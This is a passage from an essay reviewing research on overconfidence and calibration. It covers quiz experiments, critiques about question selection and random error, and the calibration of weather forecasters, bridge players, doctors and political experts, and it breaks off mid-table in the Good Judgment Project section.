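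Most of this work used small groups of American volunteers, many of them students, but overconfidence on quizzes is not limited to them. Egan (2024), in *The UK public is overconfident*, tested a representative sample of 2,024 British adults. Each of them judged 30 statements true or false and said how sure they were on a scale from 50 to 100 percent. They were 83 percent confident on average, but 68 percent of their answers were correct. Four in five were overconfident by at least 5 percentage points.

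Egan's averages combine answers given at all confidence levels, so his survey confirms that quiz takers are generally overconfident but doesn't show how often they are wrong when they say 100 percent. The size of the gap also varied a lot between statements. Only 54 percent of people knew that Will Smith won the 2022 Oscar for best actor, while average confidence was 74 percent. But 88 percent knew that Benedict Arnold was never president of the United States, and average confidence was 78 percent. A quiz of statements like the second would have made the British public look underconfident, and critics have argued that the choice of questions explains much of the overconfidence in such experiments.

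In the 1981 experiment, the people who answered "1.0" more often tended to be right less often when they did so, with correlations of −0.42 among the men and −0.50 among the women. This is partly to be expected, since someone who says "certain" only a few times can save it for her safest answers. But the average hit rate of a little over 80 percent therefore understates the accuracy of people who rarely claim certainty and overstates that of people who claim it often.

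## The dispute over whether overconfidence is real or a product of the method

People are usually overconfident on hard quizzes, but on easy ones they are often about right or even underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Experimenters decide how hard a quiz is, so critics have argued that their choice of questions produced much of the overconfidence they measured. Other critics attribute it to random errors in the numbers people write down.

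Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, tested 200 US residents on pairs of large American cities. Participants picked the city with the larger population and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. On the easy questions, which more than three-quarters of people got right, average confidence was 84.7 percent, but 92.1 percent of answers were correct. On the hard ones, average confidence was 75.1 percent, but only 45.2 percent of answers were correct. Accuracy was 47 points lower on the hard questions, while confidence was only about 10 points lower.

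The usual interpretation is that people notice when a question is hard but don't lower their confidence enough. But part of the effect is automatic if the experimenter sorts the questions after seeing the answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers, and 80 are right. If we separate the right answers from the wrong ones, she looks underconfident on the first group and badly overconfident on the second. Sorting questions by how many people got them right produces a milder form of the same distortion.

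A similar effect appears when people judge single statements on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Their probabilities tend to be too high over much of the scale when few of the statements are true, and too low when most are true. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, calls this the base-rate effect. Because of it, a person's calibration on one set of statements may be a poor guide to her calibration on a set with a different share of true ones.

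### Whether the questions were tricky

People did worse on Dorst's hard questions than the 50 percent they would have got by tossing a coin, so what they knew about cities must often have misled them. For example, Seattle is more famous than San Jose, but San Jose has more people. Almost anyone will look overconfident on a quiz with many such questions.

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) built a theory of confidence around this point. Suppose a woman doesn't know the populations of two German cities, but knows that only one has a team in the top football league. If experience has taught her that the city with the team is larger in 80 percent of such pairs, she will choose that city and say she is 80 percent confident. She will be well calibrated if the questions are a fair sample of pairs.

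Now suppose a quiz writer starts with 100 such pairs and prefers surprising answers. He keeps all 20 pairs in which the city with the team is smaller, and only 20 of the other 80. The woman still says "80 percent" each time but gets only half right. She learned the correct rate from experience, but the quiz uses an unrepresentative set of pairs.

To test this, Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people in Germany both general-knowledge questions of the kind used in earlier experiments and questions about randomly drawn pairs of West German cities. The table shows their results alongside those of Dorst, who also used randomly drawn pairs.

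| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Gigerenzer and colleagues | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| Random German cities, Gigerenzer and colleagues | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Random American cities, Dorst | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 |

The Germans' overconfidence disappeared on questions about randomly drawn cities. Their confidence was only about 4 points higher than on the general-knowledge questions, but their accuracy was 19 points higher.

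Later tests gave mixed results. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found overconfidence even with randomly drawn pairs of American states. When people judged which state had the higher high-school graduation rate, they did no better than chance but were still fairly confident. In 2000 Peter Juslin and two colleagues reviewed many quiz studies and found that average overconfidence was close to zero when the questions were a representative sample and clearly higher when experimenters had selected them. The greater difficulty of the selected questions did not fully explain this difference.

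Dorst's result also counts against the idea that random sampling removes overconfidence, since his participants were nearly as overconfident as the Germans were on the general-knowledge questions. But he drew all his pairs from 20 cities. Someone who underestimates San Jose will get several of its pairs wrong, so these questions are much less informative than the same number of unrelated ones. By the same reasoning, the German result may have been partly due to a lucky choice of subject. The many studies in Juslin's review are better evidence than either experiment alone, and they suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the average overconfidence on two-choice quizzes.

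This doesn't show which kind of quiz is more like the questions people face outside the laboratory. Guessing which of two familiar cities is larger resembles many everyday judgments, in which rules learned from experience usually work. Experts tend to disagree publicly about questions on which the usual clues conflict or have no track record. Nobody can draw a random sample of unprecedented technologies to check how often the clues are right, so good calibration on ordinary questions is only limited evidence that forecasts about such technologies are well calibrated.

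After each block of 50 questions, Gigerenzer and his colleagues also asked people how many they thought they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, these estimates were slightly too low on average, although the same people's confidence in their individual answers was almost 14 points too high. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argues that apparently stable errors, including overconfidence, disappear when researchers distinguish single cases from frequencies.

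Daniel Kahneman and Tversky replied that people's judgments of frequency also have large, systematic biases. They rejected the idea that the probability someone gives for a single case can't be criticized. In a passage Dorst quotes, they wrote that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated".

The German participants' two sets of answers were inconsistent in any case. Someone whose confidence averages 67 percent over 50 answers should expect about 33 to be right, so an estimate of 25 makes little sense. Asking people how many of their claims will turn out true may therefore be a useful check on the probabilities they give for each claim.

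### Random errors in the numbers people write

A person might say she is 80 percent sure of an answer today and 90 percent sure of it tomorrow, because her feeling of confidence is imprecise or she translates it into a number carelessly. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that such errors can look like overconfidence even if they are as likely to be too low as too high.

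Suppose a person has underlying beliefs of 70, 80 and 90 percent equally often, and these are perfectly calibrated. Each probability she states is equally likely to be 10 points below her underlying belief, equal to it or 10 points above it. That gives nine equally likely combinations of belief and error.

| Stated probability | Beliefs behind it | Share of all statements | Share of these that are true |
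|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 1 in 9 | 70% |
| 70% | 70% or 80% | 2 in 9 | 75% |
| 80% | 70%, 80% or 90% | 3 in 9 | 80% |
| 90% | 80% or 90% | 2 in 9 | 85% |
| 100% | 90% | 1 in 9 | 90% |

She says 100 percent only when she believes 90 and errs upwards, so one in ten of the statements she calls certain is false. When she says 90 percent, she is sometimes overstating a belief of 80, but she is never understating a belief of 100, because she has no beliefs that high. Anyone who looked only at these statements would call her overconfident, although her beliefs are unbiased.

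In this example the hit rate rises by 5 points for every 10 points that the stated probability rises. The slope of the calibration curve is

slope = variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of errors)

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the two variances are equal, so the slope is one half. Without errors it would be 1. The curve gets flatter as the errors get larger, or as the beliefs get closer together.

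These errors can also make the same people look both overconfident and underconfident. Suppose now that the beliefs are 80, 90 and 100 percent, still perfectly calibrated, and that anything above 100 is written as 100. Statements that are certain to be true get an average rating of 96.7 percent, because errors can only lower their ratings. But statements rated at 100 percent are true only 96.7 percent of the time, because people believed some of them were only 90 percent likely. A researcher therefore finds underconfidence when grouping statements by their true probabilities and overconfidence when grouping them by their stated ones. Erev and his colleagues used this to reconcile two bodies of research that had seemed contradictory.

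The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. People can on average overstate the chance of truly rare events, even though the events they rate as nearly impossible happen more often than they say. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) apply the idea to rare events and argue that these seemingly inconsistent errors can result from two distinct sources.

But random errors do much less to explain why people are overconfident on average. In the first example, the errors cancel out, so the average stated probability matches the 80 percent of statements that are true. Errors fail to cancel only near the ends of the scale. On a quiz with two options, someone who is guessing can't go below 50, so any error raises her stated confidence. If she writes 60 half the time and 50 the rest, she averages 55 and is 5 points overconfident. This helps to explain the hard-easy effect, since people guess more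 on hard quizzes, but only very large errors could produce the 15-point gap in the survey of British adults.

Random errors should also make people's answers inconsistent. If the person in the first example answered the same questions twice, with new errors each time, the correlation between her two sets of answers would be only 0.5. Researchers can therefore estimate how large the errors are and how much flattening they should cause. Budescu, Wallsten and Wing Tung Au published such an analysis in 1997. According to Dorst, tests of this kind suggest that errors in reporting can't account for the miscalibration observed in experiments. The 1997 result is more convincing because two of the three researchers had helped develop the noise explanation.

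Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence by random error seem to mean something different by the word than the psychologists did. The psychologists wanted to know whether people's judgment is biased, and random errors can produce the same curve without any bias. The distinction matters less to someone who hears only the stated probability. If the person in the first example says something is certain, the listener should assign it a probability of 90 percent.

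### Three kinds of overconfidence, and ranges that stay too narrow

Some of the confusion comes from using "overconfidence" for three different mistakes, which Moore and Healy distinguish. Collins gives everyday examples in *Overconfident about overconfidence*. Professional golfers typically think they sink about 75 percent of six-foot putts, but they sink closer to 55 percent (overestimation). Ninety-three percent of American drivers rate themselves as better than average (overplacement). When people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile, it does so only about half the time (overprecision).

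Moore and Healy found that people's errors about how well they did often go in the opposite direction from their errors about how they compare with others. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse.

Their explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose Maria expects to get 5 questions right on a ten-question quiz, and expects the same of everyone else. The quiz is hard, and everyone, including Maria, gets 2. She can tell it went badly but not exactly how badly, so she guesses 3 for herself. She has less evidence about the others, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated her score and also placed herself below average. If the quiz had been easy and everyone had got 8, the same reasoning might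 have led her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others. Both guesses would be too low, but she would think she was above average.

This explanation doesn't require vanity or poor reasoning, and it predicts underconfidence as often as overconfidence. Moore and Healy describe overprecision, by contrast, as more persistent than overestimation and overplacement, and note that it makes both smaller. If Maria trusted her impression of the hard quiz too much, she would move further from her original expectation of 5 and might correctly guess 2.

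Overprecision is also the kind of overconfidence that matters most for an extreme forecast. A person can consider herself an average forecaster, think poorly of her past performance, and still be too sure that a particular event will happen.

In a study of overprecision from the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. Roughly 40 percent of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only 2 percent should have. After the students saw their results and were told to widen their ranges, about 20 percent of the true values still fell outside.

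Random error could in principle explain some of this too. Suppose a person's estimates are off by amounts that follow a bell curve, and she gives ranges that should contain the truth 80 percent of the time. Half of her ranges are 50 percent wider than they should be and half are 50 percent narrower, so their average width is right. The wide ones contain the truth about 95 percent of the time and the narrow ones about 48 percent. The average is only 71 percent, because narrowing a range reduces its chance of containing the truth by more than widening it by the same amount increases it.

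In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that variation in the width of people's ranges contributed to overconfidence, but that the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow even after allowing for that variation. Some were only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an "80 percent" range of that width would contain the truth about 39 percent of the time. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers, and the width of their ranges depended a great deal on how the researchers asked for them.

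The sampling objection is also less convincing for range estimates. If selecting tricky questions could push the truth outside people's ranges, selecting easy ones should make the ranges look too wide. Dorst and Mandelkern report in an essay on overprecision that ranges almost never look too wide, and that people's 90 percent ranges usually contain the truth only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

Another proposed explanation is that people are trying to be informative. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is certain to contain the population of the United Kingdom, but it's useless. "Between 60 million and 80 million" is more helpful, though more likely to be wrong. In ordinary conversation people often prefer the more helpful answer, and they may do the same when a psychologist asks for a 90 percent range.

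If that is right, people who give narrow ranges may not be overconfident, and may only be reporting narrower ranges than they believe. Offering them bets on their own ranges could test this. The people in Gordon Pitz's experiment were eager to bet on ranges that were already too narrow, which is hard to explain as an attempt to be helpful, but the experiment was tiny. Whatever the reason, anyone who relies on such a range would do well to widen it.

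### Whether miscalibrated people are irrational

Many psychologists conclude from calibration experiments that people who are wrong more often than they expect have reasoned badly. Dorst argues that this doesn't follow, because reasonable people can be wrong too.

One of his examples is Georgie, whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook. Many of her confident answers are false, but she had no reason to distrust the book. In another example, someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. You should give each toss a 60 percent chance of landing heads, but either all ten will land heads or none will, so your 60 percent estimates will be badly miscalibrated however well you reason.

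Dorst accepts that poor calibration is often evidence of overconfidence in the sense of being surer than one's evidence justifies. Suppose Calvin is 80 percent confident in each of 50 answers. Before seeing the results, we consider it equally likely that his evidence justified an average confidence of 60 percent, 61 percent and so on up to 99. There is then a 37.5 percent chance that the justified figure was below 75, which would mean Calvin was substantially overconfident. If we learn that only 70 percent of his answers were right, the chance that he was substantially overconfident rises to 78 percent.

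But we usually also learn his score on the whole quiz. If it was unexpectedly low, the questions may have been misleading, and even answers that deserved 80 percent confidence may have been right less often. Suppose that, given his overall score, we expect only 70 percent of such answers to be right. Learning that exactly 70 percent were correct then lowers the probability that Calvin was substantially overconfident from 37.5 to 22 percent. This assumes that the low score doesn't itself show that he reasoned badly. Dorst defends that assumption by arguing that people usually pick the answer their evidence favours, even when they misjudge how strongly.

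To see how much miscalibration a perfect reasoner would show, he simulated a woman called Bianca who can tell how biased a coin is by looking at its markings. She predicts how each coin will land and always gives the right probability. Over all the simulated quizzes she is perfectly calibrated. But in the quizzes where only 60 percent of her predictions come true, her average confidence is 72.7 percent, and in those where 90 percent come true, it is 77 percent. She shows a hard-easy effect because she can't foresee the bad luck that makes some quizzes go badly.

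The hit rates of the real participants in Dorst's city quiz rose less steeply with their confidence than Bianca's did, so they fell well short of perfect rationality, though by less than the usual comparison suggests. Luck also couldn't explain how hard the hard questions were. Participants got 45.2 percent of them right, and only 183 of 8 million simulated quizzes had a hit rate of even 51.5 percent or lower.

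Dorst found two ways to make the simulation fit better. One was to add large random errors to Bianca's stated probabilities, typically about 30 percentage points. The other was to let the evidence on a whole topic be misleading, as Georgie's textbook was. With that change, the simulation needed random errors only half as large. Dorst notes that he thought of applying the second model to his study only after seeing the results, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance.

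The best reply to Dorst is that misleading evidence should make people overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. In his own model, evidence is stronger than it looks as often as it is weaker, so reasonable people's confidence should be about right on average over many topics. This prediction fits the results of the representative quizzes in Juslin's review fairly well, but it doesn't fit the ranges people give, which are too narrow in almost every study.

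Dorst tries to explain why ranges miss so often. Someone who gives a 90 percent range for the length of the Amazon is in effect 95 percent sure that it isn't shorter than the low figure and 95 percent sure that it isn't longer than the high one. In his simulations of hard quizzes, at most 75 percent of such 95 percent opinions are true. The river can't be both too short and too long for the range, so the two error rates of 25 percent add up to 50 percent, close to what experimenters find. But this explanation requires nearly every set of range questions that researchers have used to be hard in the relevant sense, and the lack of cases where ranges are too wide suggests that there is another cause.

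Answers given with complete certainty are also a problem for his account. When Bianca says 100 percent, the coin always lands as she predicts, even on a quiz that goes badly overall. In the 1977 experiments, people were wrong on roughly one in five of the answers they called certain. Bad luck can't explain those errors, so either people misjudged or misreported their confidence, or their evidence misled them. But a careful person who knows that textbooks and memories are sometimes wrong would rarely claim complete certainty about a quiz answer.

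Whether overconfident people are irrational also matters less to someone who has to rely on their estimates. If we knew that many of Georgie's 90 percent answers were wrong, we would trust the next one less, even if we thought she had reasoned perfectly from her textbook. Dorst agrees that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to improve on them. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 99 percent may likewise have reasoned well from the available evidence, but that alone doesn't make the estimate reliable.

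## Weather forecasters, bridge players and doctors

Critics of the quiz experiments object that psychologists picked the questions. A weather forecaster has to forecast every day's weather, whether it is easy or hard to predict, a bridge player has to judge whatever cards she gets, and a doctor has to judge whoever walks into the clinic. Because nobody picks these cases, their records are a fairer test of overconfidence than most quizzes, at least on the subjects they know. In the best-known studies, weather forecasters and expert bridge players were well calibrated, but doctors judging whether patients had pneumonia were not.

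### Rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, this made weather forecasting the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had examined in detail.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, summarised results from everyday forecasting and experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. A year earlier, Lichtenstein and colleagues had called forecasters "quite well calibrated" and most other people generally quite poorly calibrated.

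The temperature results are more surprising than the rain results. People's ranges for unknown quantities are nearly always too narrow, but some of the data that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed suggested that forecasters' temperature ranges were not too narrow. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the reason was training, experience, special instructions or the quantity itself. Forecasters have watched daily high temperatures vary for years, which isn't possible with a fixed quantity like the length of the Nile.

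*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* describes samples of the Weather Service's rain probabilities as relatively well calibrated and skilful, but lacking some resolution, so they were less informative than they could have been. Forecasters who stay fairly close to the local average chance of rain have fewer chances to be badly wrong, so part of their good calibration may come from caution. But they weren't just repeating the average, since meteorologists call a forecast skilful only if it does better than a simple baseline such as that average.

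Forecasters also had help from statistical models. By 1974, forecast offices routinely received the models' probabilities as guidance, according to *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). The forecaster chose the final number, but some of its accuracy may have come from the model. Researchers have found some differences in quality between the forecasters' probabilities and the models', but these don't show how well forecasters would have done alone, because they could see the model's number before giving their own. The rain record is therefore evidence about experienced people with good tools, not about unaided intuition.

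Even these forecasters didn't always report what they believed. In 1972 Murphy and Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to Weather Service offices and got 689 back. About half of the forecasters said their impressions of how the public read rain probabilities affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others moved them towards the usual frequency of rain for the place and season. For example, if two forecasters both believed the chance of rain was 70 percent in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, the first might announce 80 percent and the second 60. If the two kinds of change are about equally common, they could partly cancel out in the combined record, so a group can look well calibrated even when many of its members report probabilities that differ from what they believe.

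Murphy and Winkler also found that the forecasters were somewhat confused about probability forecasts, and recommended training them in probability and statistics. Evidently people can learn to give well-calibrated numbers without fully understanding the theory.

### Bridge contracts

In bridge, two pairs of players bid against each other, and the winning bid becomes a contract to take a certain number of tricks. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players, after the bidding, how likely the contract was to succeed. The experts' estimates closely matched how often contracts succeeded, while the amateurs were overconfident.

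Keren's explanation was largely that bridge is repetitive. Hands resemble one another, so a player who sees a certain kind of contract fail can use that experience the next time. General-knowledge questions have less in common, so learning that absinthe is a liqueur doesn't help anyone judge how sure to be about the population of Brazil.

Many chances in bridge are also easy to work out. If a contract depends on which opponent holds a missing king, and the bidding gave no clue, the chance of making it is 50 percent. If it needs two missing kings to be in the right places, the chance is roughly 25 percent. A player who knows this has a good starting estimate before considering the rest of the hand.

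But amateurs play the same repetitive game, with the same odds and immediate results. Experts have played far more hands and probably pay closer attention to the chances. Selection may also matter, since players who misjudge their contracts lose points and are less likely to reach expert level. Keren's comparison can't separate the effects of practice and talent.

The amateurs may also have been overconfident because they overrated their own skill. A contract succeeds only if the pair plays well enough, so a player who judged the cards correctly could still overestimate the chance of success.

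### Pneumonia

Doctors have long training and see many patients, but they did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009). They overestimated the probability that their outpatients had pneumonia. Their judgments were still informative, because they responded to differences in how much the presence or absence of each symptom revealed and seemed to use base rates correctly. Their main problem was that their estimates were too high, so recalibration might have helped a lot.

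A more recent survey gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Practitioners read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease before and after a test. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* gives these figures for attending physicians, the most senior group:

| Situation | Doctors' estimate | Rate according to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
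| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

The doctors' 95 percent is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1, about ten times the odds at the upper end of the correct range. The estimate for breast cancer was also at least ten times too high. Residents and nurse practitioners were further off than the senior doctors, so experience helped, but not enough to make the estimates accurate.

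Perhaps the doctors were being careful, since missing a case of pneumonia can be fatal and an unnecessary X-ray usually does little harm. That justifies ordering an X-ray when the probability is low, but it doesn't justify a higher estimate, because a doctor can say "10 percent" and still order the X-ray. But a doctor who worries about missing cases may let the worry affect her estimate. Suppose she thinks a patient's chance of pneumonia is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 percent, and considers it four times as bad to be too low as to be too high by the same amount. Her safest answer is 42 percent, rather than the 30 percent in the middle of her range, because 42 leaves only a one-in-five chance of being too low.

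Doctors do act on these numbers. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that they were more likely to diagnose pneumonia and order an X-ray when they had given it a higher probability. Most seemed to have a cutoff above which they treated the patient as having the disease, though the cutoffs differed widely between doctors. The probabilities could still be exaggerated, because a doctor who doubled all her probabilities and her cutoff would make the same decisions.

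The survey is better evidence that caution isn't the whole explanation, because its patients were imaginary and a low estimate couldn't harm anyone. One case, according to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no specific risk factors for breast cancer. Doctors may have answered out of cautious habit, but it seems more likely that many didn't know how often a positive mammogram is a false alarm.

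*Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) tried to separate what doctors believed from the caution in their predictions of how long patients would survive. The doctors treated errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, but their beliefs were not well calibrated either. If the same is true of pneumonia, the doctors' estimates were off partly because they didn't report what they believed and partly because their beliefs were miscalibrated.

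Neglecting reassuring evidence could be one source of mistaken beliefs. In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead report that doctors misused normal findings in patients with a cough. They suggest this happens because the absence of a problem is hard to think about and because patients talk mostly about what is wrong. For example, if a patient starts with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and a fever multiplies the odds by four, the chance rises to 31 percent. If clear lungs and a normal pulse then each halve the odds, the chance falls back to 10 percent, but a doctor who notices only the fever would still estimate 31 percent.

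This seems to conflict with their other study, in which doctors did respond to the absence of symptoms. Doctors may consider normal findings when comparing two patients but give them too little weight when estimating the probability for either one.

### What could explain the difference

Common explanations for good calibration are quick and clear feedback, many similar cases, known base rates and rewards for accuracy. Weather forecasters, bridge players and doctors meet these conditions to different degrees.

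| Condition | Weather forecasters | Bridge players | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, clear feedback | Within a day or so | Within minutes | Patchy, since patients who recover at home may never return |
| Many similar cases | Yes | Yes, especially for experts | Yes |
| Known base rates | Local rain records | Often easy to calculate | Often misjudged |
| Rewards for accuracy | Partly, but the public's reaction also matters | Yes, in points | Weak, since a missed case costs more than a false alarm |

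Experience with many similar cases can't explain much of the difference, because doctors also see many patients with coughs. Such experience may be necessary for accurate probability estimates, but it isn't enough.

Feedback looks more important, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), people who never learn the outcomes of the events they are judging should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Dorst's urn of double-headed and double-tailed coins shows why. Someone who predicts all ten tosses in advance will be badly miscalibrated, but if she sees the first toss, she knows which kind of coin it is and gets the other nine right. Without feedback, a person whose predictions all rest on one mistaken assumption has no way to notice the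 mistake.

But feedback doesn't always help. In one study, 56 pediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance that each of 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures would be positive. Those with more training were better calibrated on the X-rays, but calibration on the throat cultures did not improve regularly with training. About 30 percent of results were positive for each test, so a difference in base rates can't be the reason.

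The evidence on base rates is mixed. The doctors in the pneumonia study seemed to use them well, while those in the later survey were far off about common diseases. Doctors may misjudge how common something is elsewhere because they generalize from their own patients. When surgeons estimated the death rate for all surgery at their hospital, those in high-risk specialties such as neurosurgery gave figures more than twice as high as surgeons in low-risk specialties did.

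Differences in rewards could explain all three cases. Bridge players lose points for both overbidding and underbidding, while doctors have much more to fear from an estimate that is too low. However, laboratory experiments suggest that rewarding accuracy is not enough on its own to improve calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites research in which neither learning the outcomes nor being paid under a rule that rewards honest probabilities improved people's calibration.

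That paper's own experiment is a good test of whether the four conditions are sufficient. In it, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer immediately after each of the first 100 judgments. They knew that half the cells were blasts, and accurate probabilities in the final test improved their chances of a four-dollar bonus. All four conditions were present, but two of the three groups showed essentially no improvement in calibration error by the end. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so the conditions may still be sufficient over a forecaster's or bridge expert's years of practice.

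### Whether people can learn to be calibrated

The 11-session training study reduced overconfidence by showing people how their stated probabilities compared with how often they were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern, so the extra sessions seem to have added little. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training.

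These results cast doubt on whether calibration is a single skill. If practice on one subject had taught people to judge in general how much they know, it should have helped on all the tasks. Kadane and Lichtenstein went further and suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Researchers have since trained political forecasters for longer and given national security officials a two-minute briefing, but most of the evidence on whether calibration transfers between subjects is discouraging.

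The third group in the blood-cell experiment improved by seeing an AI system's predictions. After the first 100 judgments, all participants judged another 100 cells and saw the system's prediction after each one. The system was right about 94 percent of the time, but each group saw its predictions in a different form. The first group saw only "blast" or "non-blast". The second saw probabilities that matched the system's accuracy, so most were below 10 or above 90 percent. The third saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Everyone then judged new cells without help.

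Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, on the scale used in the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The researchers also fitted a curve relating the log odds people stated to the log odds that were warranted, where a slope of 1 means perfect calibration. This group's slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Leaving aside a small general bias, a stated 99 percent corresponded to a warranted probability of about 79 percent before they saw the system's probabilities and about 93 percent afterwards.

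The group with the cautious display seems to have copied the system's general level of caution. It didn't learn which cells were hard to classify. All three groups started out classifying about 70 percent of cells correctly and improved by 3 or 4 points, and the group with the cautious display did not gain significantly more resolution than the others. Copying that caution helps overconfident people, but the same display would probably harm someone who was already too cautious.

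The final test came straight after the training and used the same kind of images, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last or carry over to other subjects. Imitating an AI system also doesn't always help. In a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which the paper cites, people's confidence moved towards that of the AI system they worked with, and the majority, who started out overconfident, became worse calibrated.

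## Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Political experts rarely find out how good their probabilities are. Weather forecasters see the result the next day, but a political prediction may take years to resolve, and most pundits never state a number that anyone could score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting probability estimates from experts and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The Good Judgment Project, which he later helped to run, tested whether volunteers who received some training and regular scores could do better.

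### The experts in the 2005 study

Tetlock recruited 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. A typical question was whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports 82,361 predictions, while The Independent reports about 28,000. The smaller figure is about a third of the larger, probably because it treats the three ratings for each question as one prediction.

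The experts did badly at the ends of the probability scale. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that about 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not. Rounding can't explain the 15 percent, because the scale moved in steps of 10 percent, so only beliefs of 5 percent or less would round to zero.

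In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) put the experts' average overconfidence at 12 percentage points. It was over 20 points when the experts made long-term forecasts in their own field, and about 3 points when they made short-term forecasts outside it. The two groups of forecasts differ in both subject and time span, so we can't attribute the whole difference to expertise.

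Tetlock rejects the common summary of the study, that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. But he and his co-authors agree that the experts had trouble beating a rule that extrapolates past frequencies, at least for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. If incumbents have won 80 percent of past elections, for example, such a rule gives every incumbent an 80 percent chance. The experts also struggled to do better than people from other fields. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, wrote in its review of the book that the average forecaster barely beat random guessing, beat or tied some simple rules, and lost badly to more sophisticated statistical models.

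Some experts were consistently better than others. Tetlock called the better ones foxes, after an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory, and foxes drew on several. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, one likely reason for the experts' overconfidence is that they almost always worked out the odds as if their own view of the world were correct. Suppose an economist is 80 percent sure of her theory of currency crises, and the theory gives a 95 percent chance of a crisis this year. If the theory is wrong, she thinks the chance is 40 percent. Her estimate should be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent, but if she forgets that her theory might be wrong, she will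 say 95 percent.

When their predictions failed, many experts said they had nearly been right and that one small event had spoiled the forecast. This can be true in a particular case, but bad luck can't easily explain why so many experts were wrong more often than they expected, because good luck should also have made many poor forecasts come true. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though the foxes did this less.

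### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

The project's volunteers needed a bachelor's degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate education. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could change their forecasts until the question closed. They received a small fixed payment each year, and leaderboards showed the best Brier scores.

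In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. The training took up to an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the tournament, with 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions. They left out the selected group of top forecasters. They compared the probabilities people gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes occurred. Small differences in the last column come from rounding.

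| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
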